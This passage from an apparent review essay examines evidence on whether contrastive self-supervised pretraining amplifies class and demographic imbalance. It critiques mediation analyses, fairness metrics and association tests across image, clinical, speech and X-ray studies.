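Maity and colleagues attribute the indirect effect to representation harm, by which they mean merging. But going from A to B replaces the whole encoder, and pretraining on only 50 images of a class could also damage its features in other ways. For instance, the representations of deer might become more scattered without moving closer to those of any other class.

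Merging seems to explain only part of the harm. The average distance between two classes is evidently a poor guide to how often a classifier will confuse them. When trucks were rare, they moved 17% closer to automobiles, and the share the classifier mistook for automobiles rose by 4.5 points. When deer were rare, they moved only 5% closer to horses, but the share mistaken for horses rose by 5.5 points. SimSiam also merged automobiles and trucks slightly less than SimCLR did, yet its classifiers confused them more.

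In more than half of the extra errors on deer, the classifier mistook them for classes outside the table (birds, cats, dogs and frogs). Deer may have merged with some of those classes, or their features may just have become worse. The indirect effect is therefore best read as the total harm from imbalanced pretraining, of which merging caused an unknown share.

### The fourth classifier

Maity and colleagues don't report the fourth combination, D, which pairs the balanced encoder with imbalanced labels. Without it, the 8% figure is hard to interpret.

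The omission matters because there are two ways to split a total effect. One can change the representation first and the labels second (A to B to C), as Maity and colleagues did, or the labels first and the representation second (A to D to C). Pearl gives both splits and shows that in linear models the direct and indirect effects add up, so the order makes no difference. In other models, the treatment and the mediator can interact. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

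Merging and imbalanced labels probably interact as well. Suppose, as a simple model, that an encoder gives each image a single score, and that the scores of automobiles and trucks follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the centres of the curves are a distance d apart and the classifier sees r labelled trucks for every automobile, the best classifier mislabels this share of the automobiles:

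$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln r}{d}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table below uses invented distances of 3.5 after balanced pretraining and 2.73 (22% less) after imbalanced pretraining.

| Pretraining | Balanced labels (r = 1) | Imbalanced labels (r = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4.0% (A) | 33.2% (D) |
| Imbalanced | 8.6% (B) | 62.6% (C) |

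The total effect is 58.6 points. If the representation changes first, its share is the step from A to B, which is 4.6 points, or 8% of the total. If the labels change first, the representation's share is the step from D to C, which is 29.4 points, or 50%. The damage to the representation is the same in both calculations, but the classifier's cut-off is in a different place. With balanced labels, the cut-off is far out in the tail of the automobile curve, so few automobiles cross it when the curves move together. With imbalanced labels, it is much nearer the middle, so many more automobiles cross it.

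The mediated interaction is the part of the effect that needs both changes at once. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it, which in this notation is

$$P_C - P_B - P_D + P_A$$

In the simple model it is 24.8 points, more than five times the indirect effect from A to B. The model leaves out a lot, including how hard it is to learn from 7 or 8 labelled automobiles, so it can't predict the interaction in CIFAR-10. But it does show that the representation can matter a great deal even when the indirect share is 8%.

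For researchers who want to know whether some of an effect passes through a mediator, Nguyen and colleagues recommend the split that changes the treatment first, which here means using classifier D. If the aim is only to describe the effect, they recommend reporting both splits. They hadn't come across any methods paper that presented only the split that Maity and colleagues use. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that their split isn't the standard one, but don't explain why they chose it. Adding D would take little work, because the balanced encoder and the imbalanced labels already exist and only a linear classifier would need training.

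The representation's share of the harm also depends on how severely the experimenters cut the labels. In the simple model, with 10 labelled trucks per automobile instead of 100, the total effect falls to 26.1 points while the step from A to B stays at 4.6, so the share rises from 8% to 18%. Someone who pretrains on a skewed web collection and then labels a fairly balanced set of images would be closer to B than to C, and the representation would cause most of the harm.

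### Predicting occupations from biographies

Maity and colleagues didn't attempt a mediation analysis of the biographies, because they had no model pretrained on balanced data. They did train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict each person's occupation from the SimCSE representation. They measured gender gaps by subtracting the men's rate from the women's:

$$\mathrm{GAH}(l, m) = P(\hat{y} = m \mid l, \text{female}) - P(\hat{y} = m \mid l, \text{male})$$

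Among people whose real occupation is l, this is the difference between how often the classifier assigns occupation m to women and how often it assigns it to men. When l and m are the same, it is the difference in accuracy.

They tried three ways of weighting the training examples. The simplest counts every biography equally. The second gives women and men equal total weight within each occupation. Because 85% of surgeons are men, each female surgeon then counts about 5.7 times as much as each male surgeon. The third also gives every occupation the same total weight. Paralegals are about 0.4% of the biographies and attorneys 8.3%, so the average paralegal then counts about 21 times as much as the average attorney.

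Balancing the genders removed the gap for nurses but only reduced it for DJs and models. Large differences in accuracy remained for rappers, DJs and models, all rare occupations in which at least 85% of the people are of one gender. Balancing the occupations as well barely reduced the gender gaps further. These gaps may be noisy, though, because the test set was a quarter of the biographies and can include at most about 60 of female rappers.

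Balancing the occupations did help with a different problem, confusion between similar occupations. When Maity and colleagues balanced only the genders, the classifier recognised 14% of female paralegals and 11% of male ones. It labelled 66% of the female paralegals and 61% of the male ones as attorneys. The gender gaps are just 3 and 5 points, so a fairness audit based only on gender would reveal little wrong with a classifier that misclassifies more than 85% of paralegals. Giving the occupations equal weight reduced this confusion and largely fixed a similar one between interior designers and architects. At least part of the harm therefore came from the classifier's training, as it did with automobiles and trucks. The remaining confusion could come from the representation, or from biographies that are hard to tell apart.

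A classifier's errors can also differ by gender when its accuracy does not. The classifier was about equally accurate for female and male surgeons, but when it misclassified them, it tended to label the women as dentists and the men as physicians.

### Why merging and errors can come apart

The merging account fits the surgeons well, since female surgeons' representations are also unusually close to those of female dentists. It doesn't fit the attorneys, because female attorneys are closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys, yet Maity and colleagues found no corresponding harm in the classifier's predictions. Harm can also occur without this closeness. The classifier labels female DJs as composers much more often than it does male DJs, although female DJs are closer to male DJs than to female composers.

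Maity and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses only the features most relevant to occupation, whereas the distance between two groups depends on all the features. Suppose, for example, that a representation has two components, one for occupation (1 for attorneys and −1 for paralegals) and one for gender (1.2 for women and −1.2 for men). The cosine distance is then 0.82 between a female attorney and a female paralegal, and 1.18 between a female and a male attorney. The ratio of these distances, 0.69, looks like severe merging, but a classifier that uses only the occupation component would make no mistakes.

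This explanation is plausible but untested. It also weakens the case that a low ratio in the biographies shows a loss of information, because in the example no information about the attorney's occupation is lost. The harm would fall on people who use the distances directly, as in a search for similar candidates. One could test the explanation by recalculating the distances using only the directions the classifier relies on. If Maity and colleagues are right, female attorneys should then be much closer to male attorneys than to female paralegals.

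### How the two studies fit together

The mediation analysis helps explain why Liu and colleagues found so little damage. Their probe trains on balanced labels, so on CIFAR-10 they measured the step from A to B and left out the effect of imbalanced labels, which was by far the largest source of error for automobiles. They also averaged accuracy over all classes, while Maity and colleagues looked at the class they had cut.

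Averaging across classes can by itself make a large loss in one class look small. Cutting automobiles in pretraining lowered accuracy on them by 9.5 points, but if the other nine classes had stayed the same, average accuracy would have fallen by just under 1 point. Liu and colleagues found losses of about that size with SimSiam, 0.6 points on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points when five of the ten classes were rare, so both encoders would look robust to someone who saw only the averages.

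However, averaging doesn't explain everything. If the 1.5-point loss fell entirely on the five rare classes, each would have lost 3 points on average, far less than the 7.9 to 15.5 points in the table. The common classes probably improved, because they had 5,000 images each instead of 2,525, so the rare ones may have lost more than 3 points. But even if the common classes gained 3 points, the rare ones would have lost only 6 on average.

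The amount of labelled data probably explains some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues trained their probe on 5,000 labelled images per class, while Maity and colleagues had about 750. A probe with more labels can make better use of a faint feature, so the same damage to an encoder would cause fewer errors. The teams also used different networks, and Liu and colleagues made five classes rare at once. Running both probes on the same encoders and reporting accuracy for each class would show how much of the disagreement remains.

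### The missing supervised comparison

Like the distance ratios, these figures for the cut classes all come from contrastive models, so they can't show relative amplification. The closest test is Liu and colleagues' experiment with joined halves of photographs, in which SimCLR beat supervised pretraining on the rare classes by about 26 points. This shows that SimCLR had better features for those classes, but they didn't report either method's score after balanced pretraining, so we can't tell which one lost more to imbalance. They also designed the images to make the difference between the methods easy to see.

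Imbalanced labels also harm the classifier in a supervised model, so a fair comparison would need, for each method, one encoder trained on balanced data and one trained on imbalanced data, each tested with both balanced and imbalanced labels. Comparing the two encoders' accuracy on the class that was cut, with the labels held fixed, would show whether imbalance does more damage to a contrastive representation or a supervised one, both for users who can balance their labels and for those who can't.

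## Accuracy gaps between demographic groups

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, "automobile" was both the rare group and the class the model had to predict, so blurring automobiles with trucks was bound to reduce accuracy. Models usually don't have to predict a person's demographic group. A model that predicts which hospital patients will die doesn't have to identify anyone's race, and similar representations for Black and White patients with the same illness may be beneficial. Merging representations makes predictions about people less accurate when it moves a group towards others with a different outcome, as when female surgeons' biographies move towards those of female dentists. Results on object classes don't automatically hold for people, so researchers have to measure accuracy for each demographic group directly.

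A good test of relative amplification would vary each group's share of the pretraining data and compare a contrastive model with a supervised one trained on the same data. Several studies of demographic groups include a supervised model, which the merging experiments lacked, but very few vary the groups' shares.

### Hospital, sleep and depression records

In *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) adapted SimCLR to time series, such as two days of a patient's heart rate and blood pressure. They made positive pairs by rescaling a recording or inverting its signal. They pretrained a small encoder with three convolutional layers, then fine-tuned it on labelled data. The supervised model had a similar architecture but learned from labels from the start.

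They measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case (such as a patient who died) than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For fairness, they compared rates between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group:

$$\text{parity deviation} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{rate for the disadvantaged group}}{\text{rate for the advantaged group}}\,\right|$$

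The rates include how often the model predicts the outcome, its false positive and false negative rates, and how often its positive and negative predictions are wrong. If a model misses 30% of deaths among women and 25% among men, and women are the disadvantaged group, the ratio is 1.2 and the parity deviation, its distance from 1, is 0.2. Yfantidou and colleagues treat anything below 0.2 as acceptable. Swapping the two groups would change the deviation to 0.17.

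| Dataset | Prediction | AUC, supervised | AUC, self-supervised | Parity deviation, supervised | Parity deviation, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Death in hospital | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GLOBEM | Depression | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| MESA | Asleep or awake | 0.830 | 0.811 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The self-supervised model was slightly less accurate on all three datasets, but its accuracy was more even across demographic groups on two of them. Taken at face value, this is evidence against relative amplification.

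However, Yfantidou and colleagues didn't change the imbalance in these datasets. About 70% of the MIMIC patients are White and 87% speak English, while MESA is more balanced. MESA also had the smallest disparities, as one would expect if imbalance caused them, but its task, telling sleep from waking, may simply be easier. Smaller groups didn't always have lower accuracy either. Hispanic patients are a minority in MIMIC, yet both models had a higher AUC for them than for any other racial or ethnic group.

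### The claim of up to 30% more fairness

The headline claim that self-supervision increased fairness by up to 30% is based on the GLOBEM dataset, which tracks the behaviour of 497 people through their phones and other sensors. The rounded deviations of 0.23 and 0.17 give a reduction of 26%, so the 30% presumably comes from unrounded values.

The bigger problem is that neither model could detect depression much better than guessing. The 95% confidence intervals for their AUCs were 0.49 to 0.57 and 0.49 to 0.56. A model that guesses at random can easily look fair, because its false positive and false negative rates are the same for every group. A reduction in parity deviation therefore means little here.

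Results for small groups were also very uncertain. For people with disabilities, the AUC was 0.613 with supervised training and 0.323 with self-supervised pretraining. This drop would be severe if it were real, because a model with an AUC below 0.5 ranks people in the wrong order more often than the right one. But only about 7% of the participants, or roughly 35 people, had a disability, and the intervals were wide (0.41 to 0.80 for supervised training and 0.17 to 0.51 for self-supervised pretraining). The data are therefore weak evidence of either harm or fairness.

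Yfantidou and colleagues report five ratios for each demographic attribute. For disability, the ratio of false negative rates was 0.96 for the supervised model and 1.48 for the self-supervised one, which is much further from parity. The average deviation from parity barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20, because other ratios improved.

Averaging all the printed ratios also gives smaller gains than the published ones. On GLOBEM the deviation falls from 0.23 to 0.19, and about 62% of that fall comes from one ratio, which compares how often negative predictions are wrong in different ethnic groups. On MIMIC it falls only from 0.256 to 0.251. The self-supervised model was closer to parity for age, gender and language but further from it for ethnicity and insurance. The paper mentions six fairness metrics but lists five, so a missing sixth may explain why the published averages differ.

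The AUCs on MIMIC are more informative because the models work well there. The gap between the best-served and worst-served insurance groups narrowed from 0.195 to 0.158 because the AUC for patients who paid for themselves fell from 0.983 to 0.944. The AUC barely changed for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes (0.788 to 0.786), or for Black patients, who had the lowest AUC of any racial group (0.762 to 0.759). So the self-supervised model was more equal mainly because it did worse for the groups that were already well served.

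### Retraining part of the encoder

How Yfantidou and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder made a big difference. They used gradual unfreezing, which starts with all three encoder layers frozen and trains only a small classifier on top. They then unfroze the last layer, then the last two, and finally all three, training on the labels at each stage. They also tried other combinations, and the best-performing model had only the middle layer frozen.

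On MIMIC and GLOBEM, parity deviation was high with the whole encoder frozen, lower with part of it frozen, and high again with full supervision. Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that partial freezing preserves the general features learned in pretraining while still letting the model learn from labels.

The results with every layer frozen weigh against the idea that contrastive representations are fairer in themselves. The reported ratios average 0.27 on MIMIC and 0.23 on GLOBEM, about the same as for the supervised models. On MIMIC, the frozen model's false positive rates for the two genders differed by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.3 for the supervised model. The self-supervised model's fairness advantage appeared only after two of the three layers were retrained on labels. Choosing the best of several freezing schemes also gives self-supervised training more chances to do well than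 the supervised model had.

In another test on MIMIC, both kinds of model learned from the same number of labelled examples from each ethnic group, between 10 and 150. They were about equally fair with 20 or fewer examples per group, but the self-supervised model came closer to parity with 40 or more. This suggests that pretraining may help most when labels are scarce, but the test assumes that the labels are balanced by ethnicity.

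### Changing the racial balance of the pretraining data

*Precautionary Unfairness in Self-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, a 2022 preprint by Hong, reports that imbalanced groups in the pretraining data make contrastive representations unfair because the majority group dominates what the model learns. Fairness-focused fine-tuning methods couldn't easily repair this without losing the efficiency that makes pretraining attractive.

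Hong also proposed a measure of unfairness that doesn't need task labels, and found disparities of more than 10% with it. A training method guided by the measure improved results on 10 of 13 tasks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, when only 1% of the images had labels. These results suggest amplification relative to balanced pretraining, but they don't show that supervised training would have done better. It is also hard to tell how a change in the new measure would affect the number of mistakes made about people.

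Reducing these gaps may also take less training than Hong suggests. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021) studied batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages from the data it has seen. Updating only these statistics in a contrastive model reduced the gap for the worst-off subgroup by 36% and the average subgroup gap by 25%. The result was competitive with supervised learning, took less than a quarter of the training time and changed only 0.35% as many parameters. If such a small change helps this much, some of the unfairness probably comes from badly scaled features rather than lost information. However, the experiment varied only the fine-tuning and kept the balance of groups in pretraining the same.

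The best test so far is a chest X-ray study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), which both changed the racial balance of the pretraining data and included a supervised comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on either 180,300 X-rays with their natural racial mix or a balanced subset with 5,576 from each of five racial categories. They trained one set of encoders with SimCLR's loss, another on labels for 13 findings such as pneumonia, and a third by matching X-rays to their written reports. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier for each finding.

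A model that reads X-rays can show two kinds of disparity between demographic groups. It may be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in some groups, which lowers the AUC for those groups. Or it may rank patients equally well in every group but give one group higher scores overall. A shared cut-off for calling an X-ray positive then produces more false alarms in that group and more missed findings in the others. Changing the cut-off can fix this second problem without retraining the encoder.

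None of the 299 classifiers in this experiment had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But 259 of them had a significant racial difference in false positive rates in one hospital, and 140 did in the other.

Balancing the pretraining data did little to reduce racial differences in false positive rates. The median difference, averaged over the two hospitals, was 8.9 percentage points with natural data and 9.6 with balanced data. Lotfinia and colleagues compared 78 matching pairs of models and found that balancing changed the difference significantly in only 15, increasing it in 7 and decreasing it in 8.

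An encoder with random weights and no pretraining produced a difference of 9.3 points, which imbalanced pretraining can't have caused. The differences more likely come from the X-rays themselves, the data that trained the linear classifiers, or the shared cut-off. This resembles the mediation results for automobiles and trucks, where most of the confusion came from the classifier rather than the pretrained representation.

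The contrastive encoders were also similar to the supervised ones. The difference in false positive rates between demographic groups was significant in 74 of 78 contrastive classifiers and 73 of 78 supervised ones. Training on written reports did slightly better. The difference changed significantly in 54 comparisons between report training and one of the other two methods, and it was smaller with reports in 51 of them.

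The study doesn't rule out some relative amplification. Balancing the data cut it by 85%, to 27,880 images, and any benefit of balance could have offset the harm of having fewer images. All the encoders also started from DINOv3, a self-supervised model already trained on a huge collection of general images, so even the supervised ones weren't purely supervised. The smallest racial category was about 3% of the natural data, compared with 0.1% for the rare class in CIFAR-10.

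The AUC tests could also miss fairly large differences. In the first hospital, the racial gap in the publicly available models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. The median gap was 0.06. To check the method, they added enough noise to one group's scores to create a typical gap of 0.042, and the test detected it only about a quarter of the time.

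The most useful test of relative amplification would be whether balancing the data helps contrastive encoders more than supervised ones. Lotfinia and colleagues could test this, since they have 26 matching pairs of models for each method, but they report the changes for all methods together.

### What the X-ray results imply for MIMIC and GLOBEM

The X-ray study also shows why small differences in other studies may be due to chance. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is always above zero, because each group's AUC is estimated from a limited number of people. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would typically produce a racial gap in AUC of 0.046 at the first hospital. The racial gap that Yfantidou and colleagues measured on MIMIC narrowed by about 0.015, from 0.193 to 0.178, which chance could easily explain.

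Treating recordings as independent when many come from the same person makes the evidence for a gap look stronger than it is. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels at random, so that no real difference remained, a test that treated every image as independent still found a difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. A test that accounted for patients having several images did so 5% of the time. GLOBEM has about 8,100 recordings of 497 people, and Yfantidou and colleagues averaged over all predictions regardless of the person. If their confidence intervals also treat recordings as independent, even those wide intervals are too narrow.

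Accuracy gaps between insurance groups may reflect patients' ages more than their insurance, because Medicare mainly covers older people. In the X-ray study, most of these gaps were no longer significant once Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar ages. Age could also affect the insurance gaps in MIMIC, where Yfantidou and colleagues reported one of the clearest reductions.

### Skin lesions and heart scans

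Results are more mixed for photographs of skin. In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai (2024) compared SimCLR and three other self-supervised methods with a supervised network of the same architecture. They measured how often each classifier predicted a condition for patients in each of six skin-tone categories, then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest rates and the ratio of the lowest to the highest.

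Compared with supervised training, self-supervised pretraining raised the difference by 0.01 on average, making results slightly less equal by that measure, and raised the ratio by 0.065, making them slightly more equal. The results varied by 0.03 and 0.105 respectively, so neither change is clear. Most of the improvement in the ratio came from one of the two datasets, Fitzpatrick17k, where the supervised network's ratio was only 0.12.

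Seth and Pai conclude that the mix of skin tones in the pretraining data matters most for fairness. They compared pretraining on Fitzpatrick17k with pretraining on ISIC-2019, which has fewer images of dark skin. When they fine-tuned on Fitzpatrick17k, pretraining on it raised the ratio by 0.168, compared with 0.125 for pretraining on ISIC-2019. When they fine-tuned on ISIC-2019, the choice of pretraining dataset made almost no difference. The datasets also differ in their photographs and the conditions they show, so this is weak evidence about the effect of imbalance.

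A classifier can predict a condition at equal rates across groups without being equally accurate for them. If the condition is more common among people with light skin, an accurate classifier should predict it more often for them. Seth and Pai's results could therefore improve while diagnoses for people with dark skin got worse, or worsen while those diagnoses improved.

Contrastive pretraining looks better in a study of heart disease, although the study examined misleading clues in images, not groups of people. *Reducing Contextual Bias in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Deep Learning* (Nakashima, Salem and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive pretraining with ordinary supervised training and with starting from a model trained on everyday photographs. The contrastively pretrained models diagnosed heart-muscle disease more accurately in two sets of patients, and maps of the pixels that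 influenced them highlighted the heart itself more.

This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that self-supervised training learns features the labels don't require. But Nakashima and colleagues didn't vary the imbalance. A model can also focus on the heart and still be less accurate for some patients.

### Gaps between groups of similar size

Accuracy can differ between groups even when neither is rare. In *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery*, Zhang and Chunara (2024) pretrained MoCo v2 on nearly equal numbers of urban and rural image tiles (5,845 and 5,572) from three Chinese cities, then trained it to label each pixel as road, building, forest and so on. Accuracy still differed between urban and rural areas, especially for forest and farmland.

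Imbalance may still play a part. Rural areas have more farmland and fewer buildings than cities, so rural buildings can be rare in the data even when rural images aren't. Appearance also matters. In Zhang and Chunara's examples, the model easily found straight, paved roads but missed curved, sandy ones.

The study deliberately excluded supervised learning, so it provides no direct evidence on whether contrastive pretraining amplifies imbalances more than supervised learning does. It found similar gaps with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model trained on 11 million images, and the same groups were worse off. Contrastive learning on the study's tiles is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

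### Speech from different groups of speakers

Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Don't speak too fast*, pretrained self-supervised speech models on deliberately skewed mixes of men's and women's voices. They concluded that the models tolerate gender imbalance, since it had little effect on performance in later tasks. This agrees with the robustness result for object classes, but the study compared self-supervised models with each other, and good overall performance can still hide a gap between women and men.

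More recent work compares models whose pretraining data differ naturally. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders on every layer of several speech models. They used recordings of 1,038 people and demographically balanced the training data for word recognition. Word recognition was worse for children and non-native speakers, and small differences appeared from the first layers.

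Fine-tuning the models on English speech improved word recognition overall but barely changed these gaps, even with a method designed to reduce them. Herron and colleagues conclude that the bias arises during pretraining and is hard to remove.

Their other results make imbalance a less likely cause. The models' pretraining data ranged from 960 hours of English audiobooks to 436,000 hours in 53 languages, and one model was pretrained only on French. All of them showed similar gaps between native and non-native speakers of English. The French model's gap can't have come from a majority of native English speakers in its pretraining data, which contained no English.

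Whisper, which had supervised training on transcribed and translated speech, showed roughly the same pattern as the self-supervised models. The comparison is loose, because Whisper was trained on different data and on much more of it than most of the others, but it gives little reason to attribute the gap to self-supervised training. Some speech may be harder for any model to recognise, as Herron and colleagues also suggest. Testing an encoder with random weights, as in the X-ray study, would help show how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

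In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (September 2026), Shamsaie and Modarressi audited audio models while controlling what people say and how they say it. They used a speech synthesiser to produce 120 sentences in ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered, and in 24 voices that varied in gender, age and accent. They then measured how well simple linear models could recover the sentence or the style from each encoder, on a scale from 0 to 1.

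The table averages their results for four encoders trained mainly to transcribe or understand speech and for four self-supervised ones. The accent gap is the difference in sentence recovery between the best-served and worst-served accents. The gender gap is the difference in style recovery between women's and men's voices. Each percentage is the gap divided by the average score on the same task.

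| Encoders | Accent gap | As a share of the score | Gender gap | As a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and understanding | 0.081 | 10% | 0.031 | 10% |
| Self-supervised | 0.048 | 10% | 0.042 | 6% |

In absolute terms, the self-supervised encoders have smaller accent gaps and larger gender gaps. But they are much worse at recovering sentences and much better at recovering styles. Relative to the scores, the accent gaps are about equal for both kinds of encoder, and the gender gap is smaller for the self-supervised ones. So the audit shows no clear advantage for either kind of training on accent, and the result on gender depends on whether the gap is absolute or relative.

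Shamsaie and Modarressi attribute the gaps to leakage, their term for the overlap between the directions in a representation that carry meaning and those that carry the speaker's voice. If the overlap is large, changing the voice also changes what a linear model detects as meaning. They measure leakage as the average of cos²θ over the angles θ between the two sets of directions, so it is 0 when the sets are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the average squared difference between two groups' outputs has a lower bound proportional to leakage.

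Leakage averaged 0.51 in the transcription and understanding encoders and 0.31 in the self-supervised ones, which favours self-supervision. The paper suggests that leakage grows when one group dominates the pretraining data, but doesn't test this by varying the data. The encoders also differ in much more than their training method, and only one of the four self-supervised ones, wav2vec 2.0, uses a contrastive loss. All the test voices came from one synthesiser, although checks on real speech gave similar rankings.

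### Distances between groups of people

Yfantidou and colleagues also compared the distances between groups in self-supervised and supervised models, which the work on merging did not do. For each demographic group in MIMIC, they found the most typical patient and measured how far apart these patients' representations were. The average distance was 70% larger in the self-supervised model (7.34) than in the supervised one (4.32).

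Raw distances depend on the overall scale of the vectors, so the 70% could be misleading. Comparing distances within and between groups avoids this problem. In the self-supervised model, patients on Medicaid were closer to one another than to patients who paid for themselves, but in the supervised model they weren't. This suggests that self-supervised pretraining kept these groups more distinct, which is the opposite of relative merging. But without a model pretrained on balanced data, nobody can tell how much the imbalance changed the distances in either model.

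Yfantidou and colleagues take the extra separation between groups as a sign that the model's decisions partly depend on group-specific features, while Maity and colleagues treat a loss of separation as the harm. Both concerns are reasonable, but the same model could be judged better or worse for a greater distance between groups, depending on which one is applied.

Recent work on chest X-rays suggests that the amount of information a model carries about race doesn't reliably predict accuracy gaps between groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of using Rad-DINO, a self-supervised encoder, without changing its weights. The early layers carried the least information about race but produced the largest accuracy gaps. The method that carried the most information about race was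 also the most accurate overall, though it didn't consistently reduce the gaps.

Early layers usually also contain less of the information needed for diagnosis, so the results from them don't show that blurring groups together is harmful. Gupta and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how strongly a representation encodes race and how fairly a classifier performs. They didn't vary the imbalance or compare Rad-DINO with a supervised encoder. A change in the distance between two demographic groups' representations is therefore a reason to check the error rates, but not a substitute for them.

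## Stereotyped associations in pretrained image models

Accuracy gaps depend on the task and its labels as well as on the pretrained encoder. Other researchers look for stereotypes in the representations themselves, for example by checking whether the encoder places photographs of offices closer to photographs of men than to photographs of women. They also compare contrastive networks with a supervised network trained on the same images, which the merging experiments did not do.

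### The image embedding association test

Steed and Caliskan (2020) introduced the image embedding association test in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. People are usually faster when flowers share a category with pleasant things than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association.

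The image version replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. It uses two sets of target images, X and Y (such as men and women), and two sets of attribute images, A and B (such as careers and family). Each target image w gets a score:

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive score means that the image is closer to the career images than to the family ones. The effect size d is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

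$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

Here is a small example with invented similarities.

| Photograph | Average similarity to career images | Average similarity to family images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Man 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Man 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Woman 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
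| Woman 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Woman 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The men's scores average 0.10 and the women's −0.05. The difference is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so d is about 1.2. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. There are 20 ways to divide six photographs into two groups of three. Two of them, the real division and the one that swaps the third man with the first woman, give a gap at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three photographs per group, it could never fall below 1/20, however strong the association was.

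The test is one-sided, so it detects only associations in the expected direction. If a model placed women much closer to careers than it placed men, the p-value would be near 1 and the test would record no bias.

### Associations in iGPT and SimCLRv2

Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on two models that had learned from ImageNet without labels. One was SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR. The other, iGPT, learns to predict the next pixel of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word, so it isn't contrastive.

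At a threshold of 0.1, both models associated flowers with pleasantness, men with careers and women with family. Both also associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons (in two versions of the test), and Arab Muslims with unpleasantness. Only iGPT associated men with science, light skin with pleasantness, and thinness with pleasantness. In total, iGPT showed eight associations and SimCLRv2 showed five. At a stricter threshold of 0.01, iGPT would show three and SimCLRv2 four, so comparing these two models provides no evidence that contrastive training absorbs more stereotypes.

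A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since 15 tests would produce 1.5 false detections on average even if no associations existed. Steed and Caliskan checked the false detection rate by shuffling the flower and insect images 1,000 times, and the test found a false association 10.3% of the time.

A bigger problem is that some of the image sets are tiny. The main race test used six photographs each of European Americans and African Americans, and both models associated the African Americans slightly more with pleasantness (d was −0.62 and −0.57, neither significant). In another test with 40 photographs per group, iGPT strongly associated White people with pleasantness (d was 1.16). Because the sign of the result changes with the choice of photographs, these tests are weak evidence of how the model represents either group.

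Steed and Caliskan suggest that the models learn these associations from how photographs on the web portray people. In a similar collection called OpenImages, for instance, photographs of women are set in a home or hotel more often than photographs of men. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training images.

Even if the explanation is right, it concerns spurious correlation more than group imbalance. A model could learn the association from equal numbers of men and women if the photographs showed the men in offices and the women at home. The association test is therefore better suited to finding spurious correlations than the effects of rarity.

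### Eleven self-supervised networks trained on the same images

In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran a larger comparison of 11 self-supervised networks, one supervised network and one with random weights. All used the ResNet-50 architecture, and the trained networks had all learned from ImageNet. The researchers ran 39 tests on each network, using the images from Steed and Caliskan.

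Three of the self-supervised methods use geometric tasks, training the network to predict an image's rotation, the relative position of two patches, or the correct order of shuffled tiles. ClusterFit and online deep clustering (ODC) group similar images and then train the network to predict the groups. The contrastive methods include NPID, which treats every image as its own class, and BYOL, which uses no negative pairs. SwAV combines clustering with contrastive learning.

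The table shows how many associations each network had in its final layer at a threshold of 0.01. ImageNet accuracy comes from a linear classifier on each network's best layer.

| Network | Type | Epochs | Batch size | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Geometric | 70 | 512 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw | Geometric | 105 | 256 | 48.6 | 5 |
| Relative location | Geometric | 70 | 512 | 49.3 | 12 |
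| ODC | Clustering | 440 | 512 | 57.7 | 2 |
| ClusterFit | Clustering | 105 | 256 | 53.6 | 6 |
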